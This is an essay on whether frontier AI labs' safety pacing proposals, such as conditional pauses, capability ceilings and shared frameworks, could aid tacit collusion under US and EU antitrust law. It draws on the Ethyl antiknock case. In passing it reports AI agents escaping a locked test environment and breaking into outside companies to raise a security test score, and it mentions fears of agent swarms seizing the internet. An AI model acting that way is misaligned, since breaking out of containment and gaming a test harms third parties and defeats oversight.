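# Could AI Safety Agreements Soften Competition? Capability Limits, Release Timing and Shared Training Plans as Aids to Tacit Collusion

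## Tacit collusion and what the AI labs have proposed

Tacit collusion occurs when rivals hold back from competing, without any agreement between them, because each expects the others to respond. The standard example is two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road. Either owner could win customers by cutting the price, but each knows the other would match the cut within hours, so both keep the price high without ever speaking. Economists and competition lawyers have argued about this behaviour for most of a century, usually in relation to steel, cigarettes or airlines.

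In 2026, tacit collusion became a question about artificial intelligence. Several frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among them), came out in favour of slowing the industry down because models were improving faster than anyone could make them safe. A joint slowdown may well lower the risk of a catastrophe, but it is also a plan for competitors to compete less on improving their models, which is where they compete most. By September, paying subscribers had sued over it, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

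### Why a few rivals may compete less than many

A wheat farmer with ten thousand rivals can cut the price slightly without any of them noticing or retaliating, but a seller with three rivals cannot. In *The Theory of Monopolistic Competition* (1933), the Harvard economist Edward Chamberlin concluded that when sellers are few, each can see that a price cut will take customers from the others and lead them to respond. If all of them reason this way, they can arrive at the monopoly price without ever meeting.

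Later economists recast the argument as a game that the same firms play over and over. Suppose n identical firms sell the same product and could earn a joint profit of Π a year if all of them charged the monopoly price. A firm that goes along gets Π/n every year. A firm that undercuts by a hair takes nearly the whole market and earns about Π, once. From the next year on the others price at cost in retaliation, and nobody earns anything. Which course pays better depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a firm values next year's profit against this year's. Going along pays when

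(Π/n) ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ Π, or more simply δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. With more rivals, each firm's share of the profit shrinks while the profit it could take by undercutting stays the same, so holding back requires more patience. If the firms met only once, they would have no future profits to lose, and undercutting would always be more profitable.

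The frontier labs fit this picture in that there are only a handful of them and they compete again every few months, with each new model. In other ways they fit it badly. The calculation only works if the products are identical, every firm sees a price cut immediately, no new firms enter and retaliation hurts. A lab that quietly trained a much better model might gain a lead that its rivals could not punish. Even where the inequality holds, it only shows that restraint *can* last. The same firms could also settle into ordinary competition, or into any price in between, and they still have to arrive at the same one.

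Talking is the easy way for rivals to coordinate. When they hold back because they have agreed to, in speech or in writing, the collusion is express and is commonly called a cartel. Customers may not be able to tell a cartel from tacit collusion, since they can pay the same price under either. Under American law, whether the collusion is legal depends almost entirely on how the firms arrived at that price.

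### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against cartels, forbids "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Each of these requires at least two parties. A lab that slows down on its own has made no agreement, so it does not violate Section 1, even if its managers hope that other labs will follow and those labs do. Lawyers call the resulting pattern conscious parallelism, and the Supreme Court held in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) that parallel behaviour does not by itself prove a conspiracy.

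In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, shows that the legal risk of a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett depends on how labs carry it out. Under the scheme, evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, other developers are notified and stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. Felstead sees little legal risk if each lab decides for itself whether to stop, but far more if the labs sign a pact to stop. A middle version, in which each lab contracts separately with a shared auditor, is easier to defend than a pact, but one firm's failed test still holds back another firm's product. The features that would make a pause work (firm commitments, notification, verification, consequences for defectors) are also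 good evidence that an agreement exists.

Once there is an agreement, courts judge it under one of two rules. Most agreements between competitors fall under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. A narrow group falls under the per se rule, which makes them illegal whatever reason the parties give. Price fixing is the standard example, and agreements to limit output are another. Felstead fears that courts would apply the per se rule to a coordinated pause, since in form it is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. He cites the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn output limits between rivals per se.

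The word "ordinarily" allows for exceptions. In that case the Court declined to use the per se rule because college teams cannot put on a football season without agreeing on many things, but it still struck down the television restrictions under the rule of reason. A safety coalition, meaning labs that join in a restraint for safety's sake, would presumably argue that it too should be judged under the rule of reason. That might not help it much, because the benefits that count under that rule are benefits to competition, and safety is not obviously one. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that judges might be more sympathetic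 to AI labs, because the harm in question is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers have to consider the prospect of years of litigation and triple damages, which can stop a deal that would have survived in court.

European law covers more conduct than American law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union applies to agreements and also to "concerted practices", which fall short of an agreement. In *Dyestuffs* (1972), the Court of Justice explained that firms engage in a concerted practice when they knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition. Rivals who tell each other what they intend to do, and then act with that knowledge, can therefore infringe Article 101 even if none of them promised anything. But Article 101 does not cover all tacit collusion. Firms may adapt intelligently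 to what they see their competitors doing, and in *Wood Pulp* (1993) the Court held that parallel prices prove coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation for them. Since American courts will also infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, the two systems probably differ less in practice than their legal texts suggest.

### Turner against Posner

Both systems, then, leave pure tacit collusion alone. Whether they should is an old quarrel, and the classic statements on each side are American.

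In the *Harvard Law Review* in 1962, Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor and economist who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, made the case for leaving tacit collusion alone. He argued that a firm with few rivals that considers their reactions before cutting its price is doing what any sensible seller would do, and he thought it a stretch to call that a conspiracy. His other objection, which has lasted better, was that courts had no good remedy. An injunction would have to tell the firm to behave irrationally by ignoring its rivals when it set prices, or else the court would have to set the prices itself and become a regulator. If markets with few sellers produce high prices, Turner thought, the cure is to change the structure of the market, by breaking up firms if necessary.

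Richard Posner, then a law professor and later a federal appeals judge, answered in the *Stanford Law Review* in 1969. He denied that market structure compels firms to collude. He argued that coordinating without words is hard, that many concentrated industries fail at it, and that firms that succeed have chosen to collude. One firm raises its price in the hope that the others will follow, and they do. To Posner this looked like offer and acceptance, made through conduct rather than speech, so Section 1 could cover it without much difficulty. Firms that collude tacitly also weigh profits against costs, so penalties should deter them just as they deter cartels, and courts could use economic evidence to decide where to look for collusion.

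The main question is whether a court can say what the firm should have done instead. American courts have mostly sided with Turner. In 2015 Posner himself applied the rule that tacit collusion does not violate Section 1, when he wrote the appeals court's opinion in a case about the price of text messages.

Frontier AI strengthens both sides of the argument. Turner's worry about remedies becomes more serious, because if four labs each delay a model while watching the other three, a court that wanted to restore competition would have to order someone to release a system that its makers consider dangerous. But Posner's analogy also fits unusually well, because Anthropic has openly made a conditional offer. In a June 2026 essay that Felstead discusses, it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

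### The petition of July 2026

A month later the idea had spread beyond one company. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, apparently to get a better score on a security test. A week after that, employees of the frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement addressed to the US government. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,386. They included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

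The signatories wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing later, backed by a third party.

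The signatories said competitive pressure prevents a slowdown, since no company or country wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likened this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by breaking ranks whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. Economists use the same puzzle to describe a cartel, whose members would all like everyone to show restraint but are each tempted to cheat. When lab employees complain that competition keeps them from slowing down, they are describing the kind of pressure that antitrust law is meant to preserve. The two cases differ in who gains from the restraint. A price cartel benefits its members at their customers' expense, whereas a slowdown, if the signatories are right about the danger, benefits nearly everybody, possibly with some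 extra gain for the members.

The petition did not define "pacing" precisely. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level get built within a given jurisdiction. Rivals could coordinate on either the capability level or the date.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, turned the general idea into a plan and gave two reasons for urgency. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. Second, the OpenAI break-in suggested what a more capable swarm of agents might do. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to have outsiders confirm it, though he did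 not propose a halt to training. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would help a great deal.

Amodei's first step is embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with employee-like access to a lab who check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. His precedent is bank supervisors who work inside the banks. Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to this step. In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments would seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance can be verified. The steps need not happen in strict order, and Amodei expected some to be much harder than others.

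The second step raises competition law issues, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that he said coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would not wait for one.

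Amodei also wrote in the essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a phrase an antitrust lawyer would notice. It can be read innocently as a solution to the dilemma in the petition, because a careful lab would no longer lose its place to a careless one. But a restraint under which no member loses ground to the others is also just what makes collusion attractive. I see no way for the arrangement to have the first effect without the second.

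Some of the pressure to coordinate came from public officials. In a September letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called coordinated initiatives to pace AI development "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". The letter did not have the force of law. Felstead argues that the antitrust problem would largely disappear if a law obliged labs to stop at some threshold, since obeying a legal mandate is not a conspiracy. By November Amodei was moving toward legislation. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law based on five principles, including embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI and pacing. Such a law would change who is liable but not necessarily the economics, since a ceiling imposed by Congress can soften competition as surely as one the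 labs agree among themselves.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the only document that the heads of the big companies have signed, is far milder. President Trump and six executives signed it on 29 September 2026: Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (which other reports call SpaceXAI) and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia.

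They committed their companies to "four layers of controls and audits". Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, watching for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems they should not access. An internal team is to check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator is to check again. A committee of independent directors is to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves, and reports that Amodei called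 the accord only "a start".

The reported terms don't limit what models may be able to do or how fast they may improve, include any understanding about release dates, or require companies to tell rivals about their training plans. If anything, they favor independent development. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". These terms don't describe a cartel, but a competition lawyer would ask about a clause near the end in which the companies agree to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. Rivals in many industries do this lawfully, but it gives the heads of competing labs a standing reason to talk, and what they talk about will matter more than the four layers.

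### Good motives, three practices

Much of the public argument has been about whether the labs are sincere. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that his company is winning the race he wants to slow.

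A safety agreement can be sincere and still have a collusive effect. If every lab's chief executive sincerely fears a disaster and they agree to hold their best models back for a year, the world may be safer. But customers will also have worse models that year, and the labs will avoid heavy spending to keep up with each other. This effect on customers is real even if the fear is sincere, and it is not evidence that the fear is fake. A cynical pact to protect profits could also happen to prevent a disaster. In *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918), an early statement of the rule of reason, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that good intentions do not make a bad restraint lawful, though knowing the parties' purpose may help a court predict the restraint's effects.

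Plenty of cooperation on safety does not touch pace at all. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources, and labs could do a good deal of that without anyone training a model more slowly. Three practices come closer to the bone:

- A capability ceiling is a shared limit on how capable models may become, or on how fast they may improve. Amodei's second step and his later speed limits are of this kind.
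- Release coordination is a shared rule or understanding about when new models reach customers. None of the documents above sets a timetable, but a joint pause implies one.
- Mutual disclosure means labs telling one another, directly or through a third party, about planned training runs, computing power or launch dates. Embedded evaluators need not lead to this. An inspector who knows four labs' plans is not the same as four labs knowing each other's, but someone would have to keep it that way.

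Any of these might soften competition in output, quality or price. Output means how many models the labs train and release, and how much use of them they sell. Quality means mostly capability and how quickly it improves. Price is what a subscriber pays each month or a business pays per use. The textbook theory of collusion is mainly about price, but the labs' proposals affect quality first, so the theory does not automatically apply to them. Competition can also soften in one of the three without softening in the others. Labs held to the same level of capability might compete harder on price because they have few other ways to compete. Or they might have little reason to cut the price of their current models if no better one is due next quarter.

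## What makes a practice "facilitating"

A facilitating practice is conduct that makes collusion, tacit or express, easier to reach, monitor or enforce. Tacit collusion is hard because rivals have to arrive at the same price, or the same pace, without discussing it. The first firm to raise its price or slow down risks losing customers until the others follow, and once they all have, each can gain by quietly competing harder again.

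A facilitating practice is distinct from the collusion it may aid. A shop that promises to match any competitor's price hasn't raised its own price or agreed anything with the shop next door, and it may only want to look like good value. Economists care about how the promise affects the neighbour's incentive to cut prices. That effect doesn't depend on the shopkeeper's motives, although motives matter more in court.

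### How a practice changes the sums

The standard account comes from Salop (1982), *Practices That (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Coordination*. Steven Salop, an economist, had worked on an antitrust case that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought against makers of petrol additives, and he used two of the companies, Ethyl and DuPont, in a made-up example. He published a version as a book chapter in 1986.

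In the example, each firm chooses a high price or a low one, and no newcomer can enter. If both choose the high price, each earns 100. If both choose the low price, each earns 70. If only one chooses the low price, it earns 140 and the other loses 10. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, since each firm does better with the low price whatever the other charges.

Some practices help by giving rivals information. Sellers may check price quotes with each other or announce price changes in advance, so rivals discover secret discounts sooner. Suppose Ethyl earns 140 until DuPont notices its price cut and 70 after DuPont has matched it. Leaving aside Ethyl's impatience, the cut is profitable only if DuPont fails to notice it for more than three sevenths of the period. Faster detection can be enough to keep the price high, even though profits at each price are unchanged.

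Other practices change the profits themselves, which Salop called incentive management. Suppose each firm signs a contract that makes it pay a third party 50 whenever it charges less than its rival. Undercutting now earns a firm 90, which is less than the 100 it earns by keeping its price high. The penalty also helps the firms reach the high price. If Ethyl raises its price, DuPont earns 100 by following and only 90 by staying put, so Ethyl can expect DuPont to follow. The contracts leave both firms better off, and neither ever has to pay the penalty.

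Firms can write much the same penalty into contracts with their own customers. In a most-favoured-nation clause, the seller promises a customer the best price it gives anyone. The Justice Department alleged that General Electric and Westinghouse used such clauses when they sold turbine generators to power companies. A seller that offered a later buyer a lower price owed earlier buyers a rebate, so each discount cost it more than the price cut on the new sale.

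### The promise to match

A meeting-competition clause is the shopkeeper's promise put into a supply contract. In its strictest version the seller must match any lower price that a rival offers the customer. If both firms give this promise, neither can be the only one with a low price, and the outcome that made undercutting attractive disappears:

| | No practice | Penalty of 50 for an unmatched cut | Both firms must match |
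|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the high price | 100 each | 100 each | 100 each |
| Only one charges the low price | 140 for it, −10 for the other | 90 for it, −10 for the other | Cannot happen |
| Both charge the low price | 70 each | 70 each | 70 each |

A firm that cuts its price under the matching promise wins no customers from its rival and moves both firms from 100 to 70. The promise therefore removes the reason to offer customers a lower price, even though it looks like a favour to them. It also makes price increases safer. A seller with the clause in its contracts can raise its list price first without losing sales, because its existing customers keep paying the rival's lower price until the rival raises its own. The rival therefore gains nothing by waiting.

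Many real clauses are "meet or release" clauses, under which the seller can either match a lower offer or let the customer buy elsewhere. The additive makers used this version, and customers had to show their supplier evidence of the better offer before leaving. Salop therefore thought the clause worked mainly by informing sellers of rivals' offers, which made it hard to poach a customer in secret. A clause without the release is a more convincing threat to rivals, but it may force the seller to sell below cost.

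A buyer has good reason to accept such a contract, because it insures the buyer against paying more than the going rate and hardly affects the general price by itself. But many such contracts together can raise that price, so all buyers may pay more.

It is less clear how often this happens. Salop cited a laboratory experiment by David Grether and Charles Plott, modelled on the additives industry, in which most-favoured-nation clauses, public prices and advance notice of increases together raised prices significantly. The experiment had too few rounds to show which practice was responsible. Salop did not want courts to ban the clauses outright, because they can have benefits, such as letting a customer sign before it has finished shopping around. He thought each case would depend on the industry.

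### The Ethyl case

The additives, known as antiknocks, were lead compounds that stop petrol from igniting too early in an engine. Ethyl was the only American maker until Du Pont entered in 1948, followed by PPG in 1961 and Nalco in 1964. In 1974 Du Pont (38.4%) and Ethyl (33.5%) still made most of the sales, while PPG had 16.2% and Nalco 11.8%. According to the FTC's 1979 complaint, Ethyl's antiknock sales in 1977 were more than $200 million.

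The market was unusually well suited to tacit collusion. The compounds were the same whoever made them, and refiners had no cheaper way to get the same result, so they bought about as much at a high price as at a low one. New entrants were unlikely because demand was falling. Lead ruined the catalytic converters in new cars and regulators were restricting its use, so annual sales fell from over a billion pounds in 1974 to about 400 million in 1980.

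The FTC challenged four practices:

- The firms quoted only delivered prices, with freight included.
- Du Pont and Ethyl put most-favoured-nation clauses in their standard contracts, and Nalco put them in many of its own.
- The firms' contracts promised customers at least 30 days' notice of price changes.
- The firms gave the press advance notice of price increases.

The FTC argued that the practices reduced each firm's uncertainty about the others' prices and so helped keep prices high and uniform. It did not allege any agreement, express or tacit. It relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair methods of competition" and reaches further than the Sherman Act. The firms replied that Section 5 still required an agreement, but the FTC rejected that argument in its 1983 opinion. The Commission thought it enough that the industry was prone to coordination and was performing uncompetitively,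 and that the practices had no offsetting benefit for competition.

The Commission voted three to one to condemn the combination of delivered prices, most-favoured-nation clauses and notice beyond the 30 days in the contracts. It let the 30-day notice and the press announcements stand. Its order covered only Du Pont and Ethyl.

On 23 February 1984, the Second Circuit appeals court threw out the FTC's order. In *E.I. du Pont De Nemours & Co. v. F.T.C* (1984), Judge Mansfield found that the FTC had not proved much harm to competition. Nalco sold more than 80% of its compounds below list price, and PPG's discounts rose from a third of its sales to 58%. Du Pont and Ethyl responded with free equipment and other services that rivals could not easily put a price on. Advance notice of price increases made little difference, because refiners phoned other makers for a better offer as soon as they heard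 of an increase, so those makers usually knew within hours. The practices also began when Ethyl had no rivals to coordinate with, and its market share had since fallen from 100% to about a third.

Some of this evidence could support the FTC just as well. Du Pont announced several increases in 1977 and 1978, Ethyl answered with smaller ones, and Du Pont came down to Ethyl's level. Mansfield took this as a sign that raising prices remained risky. But a notice period makes it less risky to try an increase, because the firm can withdraw it before it takes effect, and this is how Salop would expect the practice to help. Du Pont and Ethyl also earned returns well above one and a half times the chemical industry's average in every year from 1974 to 1979. The FTC's main difficulty was proving that the clauses caused the high prices. With four sellers, identical products and customers who would buy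 anyway, prices might have been just as high without them.

Mansfield also wanted a standard that companies could follow. Under the FTC's approach, a firm would have had to study all its rivals' conduct to know whether its own ordinary contract was lawful. He held that if the firms have no tacit agreement, the FTC must show "at least some indicia of oppressiveness", such as evidence that the firm had an anticompetitive purpose or the absence of an independent legitimate business reason for its conduct. The antiknock makers had legitimate business reasons. Ethyl had started quoting delivered prices in 1937 because customers wanted them, its most-favoured-nation clause reassured small refiners that large ones would not get a better deal, and advance notice helped buyers plan.

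Judge Lumbard agreed that the FTC had failed to prove harm, but he would have left open whether it could ban such practices with stronger evidence. He noted that Section 5 might be well suited to these practices, since violations lead only to orders about future conduct, not to criminal penalties or triple damages.

The decision binds courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and several of the frontier labs are based in California. California's federal appeals court had set aside a similar FTC order in *Boise Cascade* (1980) because the agency had not shown any effect on prices. A company can generally challenge an FTC order wherever it does business, so a lab could choose its preferred court, and neither precedent would help the FTC much.

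### With and without an agreement

Ethyl faced a much simpler FTC case years later. According to the FTC, Ethyl agreed with the British firm Octel between October 1993 and March 1994 to stop making antiknock compounds. Agreements to limit output are ordinarily illegal per se. The FTC's proposed settlement required Octel to change the price and volume terms of its contract with Ethyl and barred the two companies from disclosing certain prices to each other.

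Rivals can also agree to adopt a facilitating practice while leaving each firm free to set its own prices and output. The US agencies have challenged agreements to restrict comparative advertising of car prices, for example. Section 1 applies because the firms have made an agreement, but courts will more often judge the practice under the rule of reason, and it may survive. The agencies have allowed some advertising restrictions because those restrictions seemed likely to prevent customers from being misled. The FTC even insisted on a most-favoured-nation clause in its settlement over the merger of AOL and Time Warner.

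If each firm adopts the practice on its own, as the antiknock makers did, Section 1 applies only if a court infers an agreement from evidence beyond the parallel conduct ("plus factors"). Without an agreement, the FTC can still bring a case under Section 5, but it must meet Mansfield's test. European law has no equivalent of Section 5 for this purpose, so firms are liable only if they have engaged in at least a concerted practice.

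### AI promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic made a conditional offer in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. If labs could check on one another, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

Anthropic offered to follow its rivals when they compete less, whereas a meeting-competition clause commits a seller to follow them when they compete harder. The offer is closest to Salop's account of price increases, in which the clause keeps the first seller to raise its price from losing sales while it waits for the others. The offer also implies a threat, because a lab that pauses only while its rivals pause will presumably start again when they do.

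So far, Anthropic's offer does much less to facilitate collusion than a matching clause would. Rivals believe a matching clause because customers can enforce it in court, but nobody could sue Anthropic over what it expected to do. Customers also tell a seller about rival offers, whereas Anthropic warned that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Systems for verifying training runs do not yet exist, so no lab can currently meet the offer's condition, and the statement has little effect on what rivals know or what they would earn by pressing ahead.

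Each lab may also wait for the others to pause first, a problem Tom's Hardware summed up in the heading "No, you hang up first". Salop's penalty has the same problem, because if neither firm trusts the other to follow a price increase, both can stay at the low price for good. Anthropic recognised that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, plans to help develop ways to verify a pause. If labs could confirm within days that a rival had resumed training, they would have an information device of the kind Salop described, and the conditional offer would be far more credible.

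OpenAI's safety rules contain something closer to a matching clause. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, said that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also "still keep safeguards at a level more protective". OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, so the wording may not last.

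Safeguards are expensive, so firms might undercut each other on them as they do on price. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it monitored. A lab that skips such measures can launch sooner and more cheaply, but it has less to gain if it expects OpenAI to relax its own rules in response. The clause could then help keep safeguards in place across the industry, much as a price-matching promise keeps prices up, except that the public wants the safeguards.

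The sentence drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). This is understandable, because a standard that is loosened whenever a rival behaves badly may end up little higher than the rival's. Whether the clause deters or spreads bad behaviour depends on the rival. A lab that cuts corners to win OpenAI's customers has reason to fear a response, but one that is far behind, or that sincerely thinks its model harmless, will probably release it anyway.

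The clause is a weak deterrent because OpenAI says only that it "may" respond, the checks would take time, and it promises not to go all the way down to its rival's level. But these limits also reduce the damage if deterrence fails, which seems the right trade-off for a safety rule.

OpenAI's Charter, in a passage Felstead quotes, makes a more drastic promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The promise would not discourage a rival from racing, since it rewards whoever is about to win. If OpenAI ever kept it by arrangement with the winner, a court might find the arrangement less like the 1984 case than like the later deal under which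 Ethyl stopped manufacturing.

### Whether a lab could promise anything else

The labs can reasonably reply that in a race, a conditional promise may be the only rational one. Anthropic argued that a pause by a single lab would do little except change who was in front, and that a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Felstead points to the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, asked all labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would. If so, a lab that made an unconditional promise would lose its position and add almost no safety, and it would be strange to criticize a lab for making its promise conditional.

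This argument is convincing for long pauses but too strong for short ones, because labs do sometimes hold back alone. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, on the latest models the company intended to deploy. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold, and it made neither decision conditional on what rivals did. It had private reasons for caution, since its own agents had just broken into other companies' systems. A lab can sensibly stop by itself when the delay is short or when it would bear much of the harm, but it needs a condition about rivals when the delay is long and most of the benefit goes to other people.

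The reply also creates a legal problem. Ethyl's reasons for quoting delivered prices applied regardless of what Du Pont did, so they were plainly independent, whereas Anthropic's reason for pausing only if others pause depends on what the others do. A court could accept preventing a catastrophe as legitimate and still doubt that Anthropic's reason was independent.

The difficulty would be greater in a Sherman Act case. Judges infer an agreement from "plus factors", one of which is conduct that would go against a firm's interest unless its rivals did the same. If four labs paused in the same week, a plaintiff could quote their own argument for a conditional pause, that pausing alone would hurt them too much, as evidence that they had agreed to pause together.

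OpenAI's clause carries less antitrust risk. A lab has reasons to use safeguards whatever its rivals do, such as avoiding lawsuits and keeping its customers' trust. Relaxing them because a competitor has gained an advantage may be alarming, but it is a form of competition, which antitrust law does not forbid.

### Frameworks that labs copy from one another

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three had the same basic design, in which the lab tests its models for dangerous capabilities and applies stricter safeguards once a model crosses a threshold.

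If the labs never discussed their practices and each copied what it liked from what the others had published, the case would be close to that of antiknock compounds, where Du Pont and the later entrants adopted practices that Ethyl had started. Under Mansfield's test, each lab would need only a legitimate reason of its own, and complying with regulation is now an easy one to give. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that answer to the same regulators will write similar documents.

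Lawful copying can still make rivals more predictable. Anyone who reads several similar frameworks can work out roughly when each lab will have to stop and add safeguards, and a lab that expects its rivals to be delayed has less reason to hurry. The shared safety standards that OpenAI called for in November 2026 would make rivals more predictable still. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) presents this as an advantage, since each lab would know more about what its rivals were required to do. In the antiknock case, the FTC objected to practices because they reduced uncertainty between rivals.

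The effect of copied frameworks alone is probably small. Salop thought that product standards can remove some competition, because no seller can offer more or less of a standardised feature, but that their benefits generally outweigh this. Labs that share a minimum standard of safety testing can still compete on model quality. The FTC could not prove harm to competition in antiknock compounds, even though the market was shrinking and its four sellers sold the same chemical. AI is much less suited to collusion, because models differ, demand is growing, and a lab that pulls ahead can win a lot of business.

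A court would have more reason to worry about terms that are useful to a lab only if its rivals adopt them too. A threshold for help with biological weapons protects a lab and the public whether or not other labs have one. A rule that a lab will delay its launch until its rivals have passed the same test is harder to explain on those grounds. How the labs came to share a term would also matter. The White House accord commits its signatories to regular meetings on safety standards. If they settled on a common clause about rivals at one of these meetings, they would have an agreement to adopt it, and Section 1 would apply even if the clause was copied word for word from a framework that OpenAI had written alone.

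## Agreed ceilings on capability

The antiknock makers' contracts left each firm free to set its own price. A capability ceiling goes further, because labs that share one have already agreed on part of what they would otherwise compete over. By the end of November 2026, senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic had called for ceilings. They did not all want to limit the same thing, and what a ceiling limits affects how much competition remains.

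### What a ceiling can limit

The simplest ceiling is an absolute level of capability that no model may exceed. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" (superintelligence means AI that far outperforms humans). They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and credited commercial competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. They presumably mean a level well above today's models.

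Any such limit needs a unit of measurement. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Take the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, average the negative logarithms, and the result is the loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and OpenAI's latest models have brought the figure below 0.8. (Perplexity itself cannot fall below 1, so these are presumably losses or some rescaled score.)

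Pachocki wants labs to commit to common limits on such scores and to cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough to meet a stated milestone. He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

Within two weeks, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It describes a model after pretraining, when the model learns to predict text, and doesn't measure what the model later learns through reinforcement learning, such as how to write code and solve science problems. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project thought a simple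 perplexity cap would do some good, though less than other pacing proposals, and pointed out that labs could game it. For example, a lab could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and that model would score badly on ordinary text.

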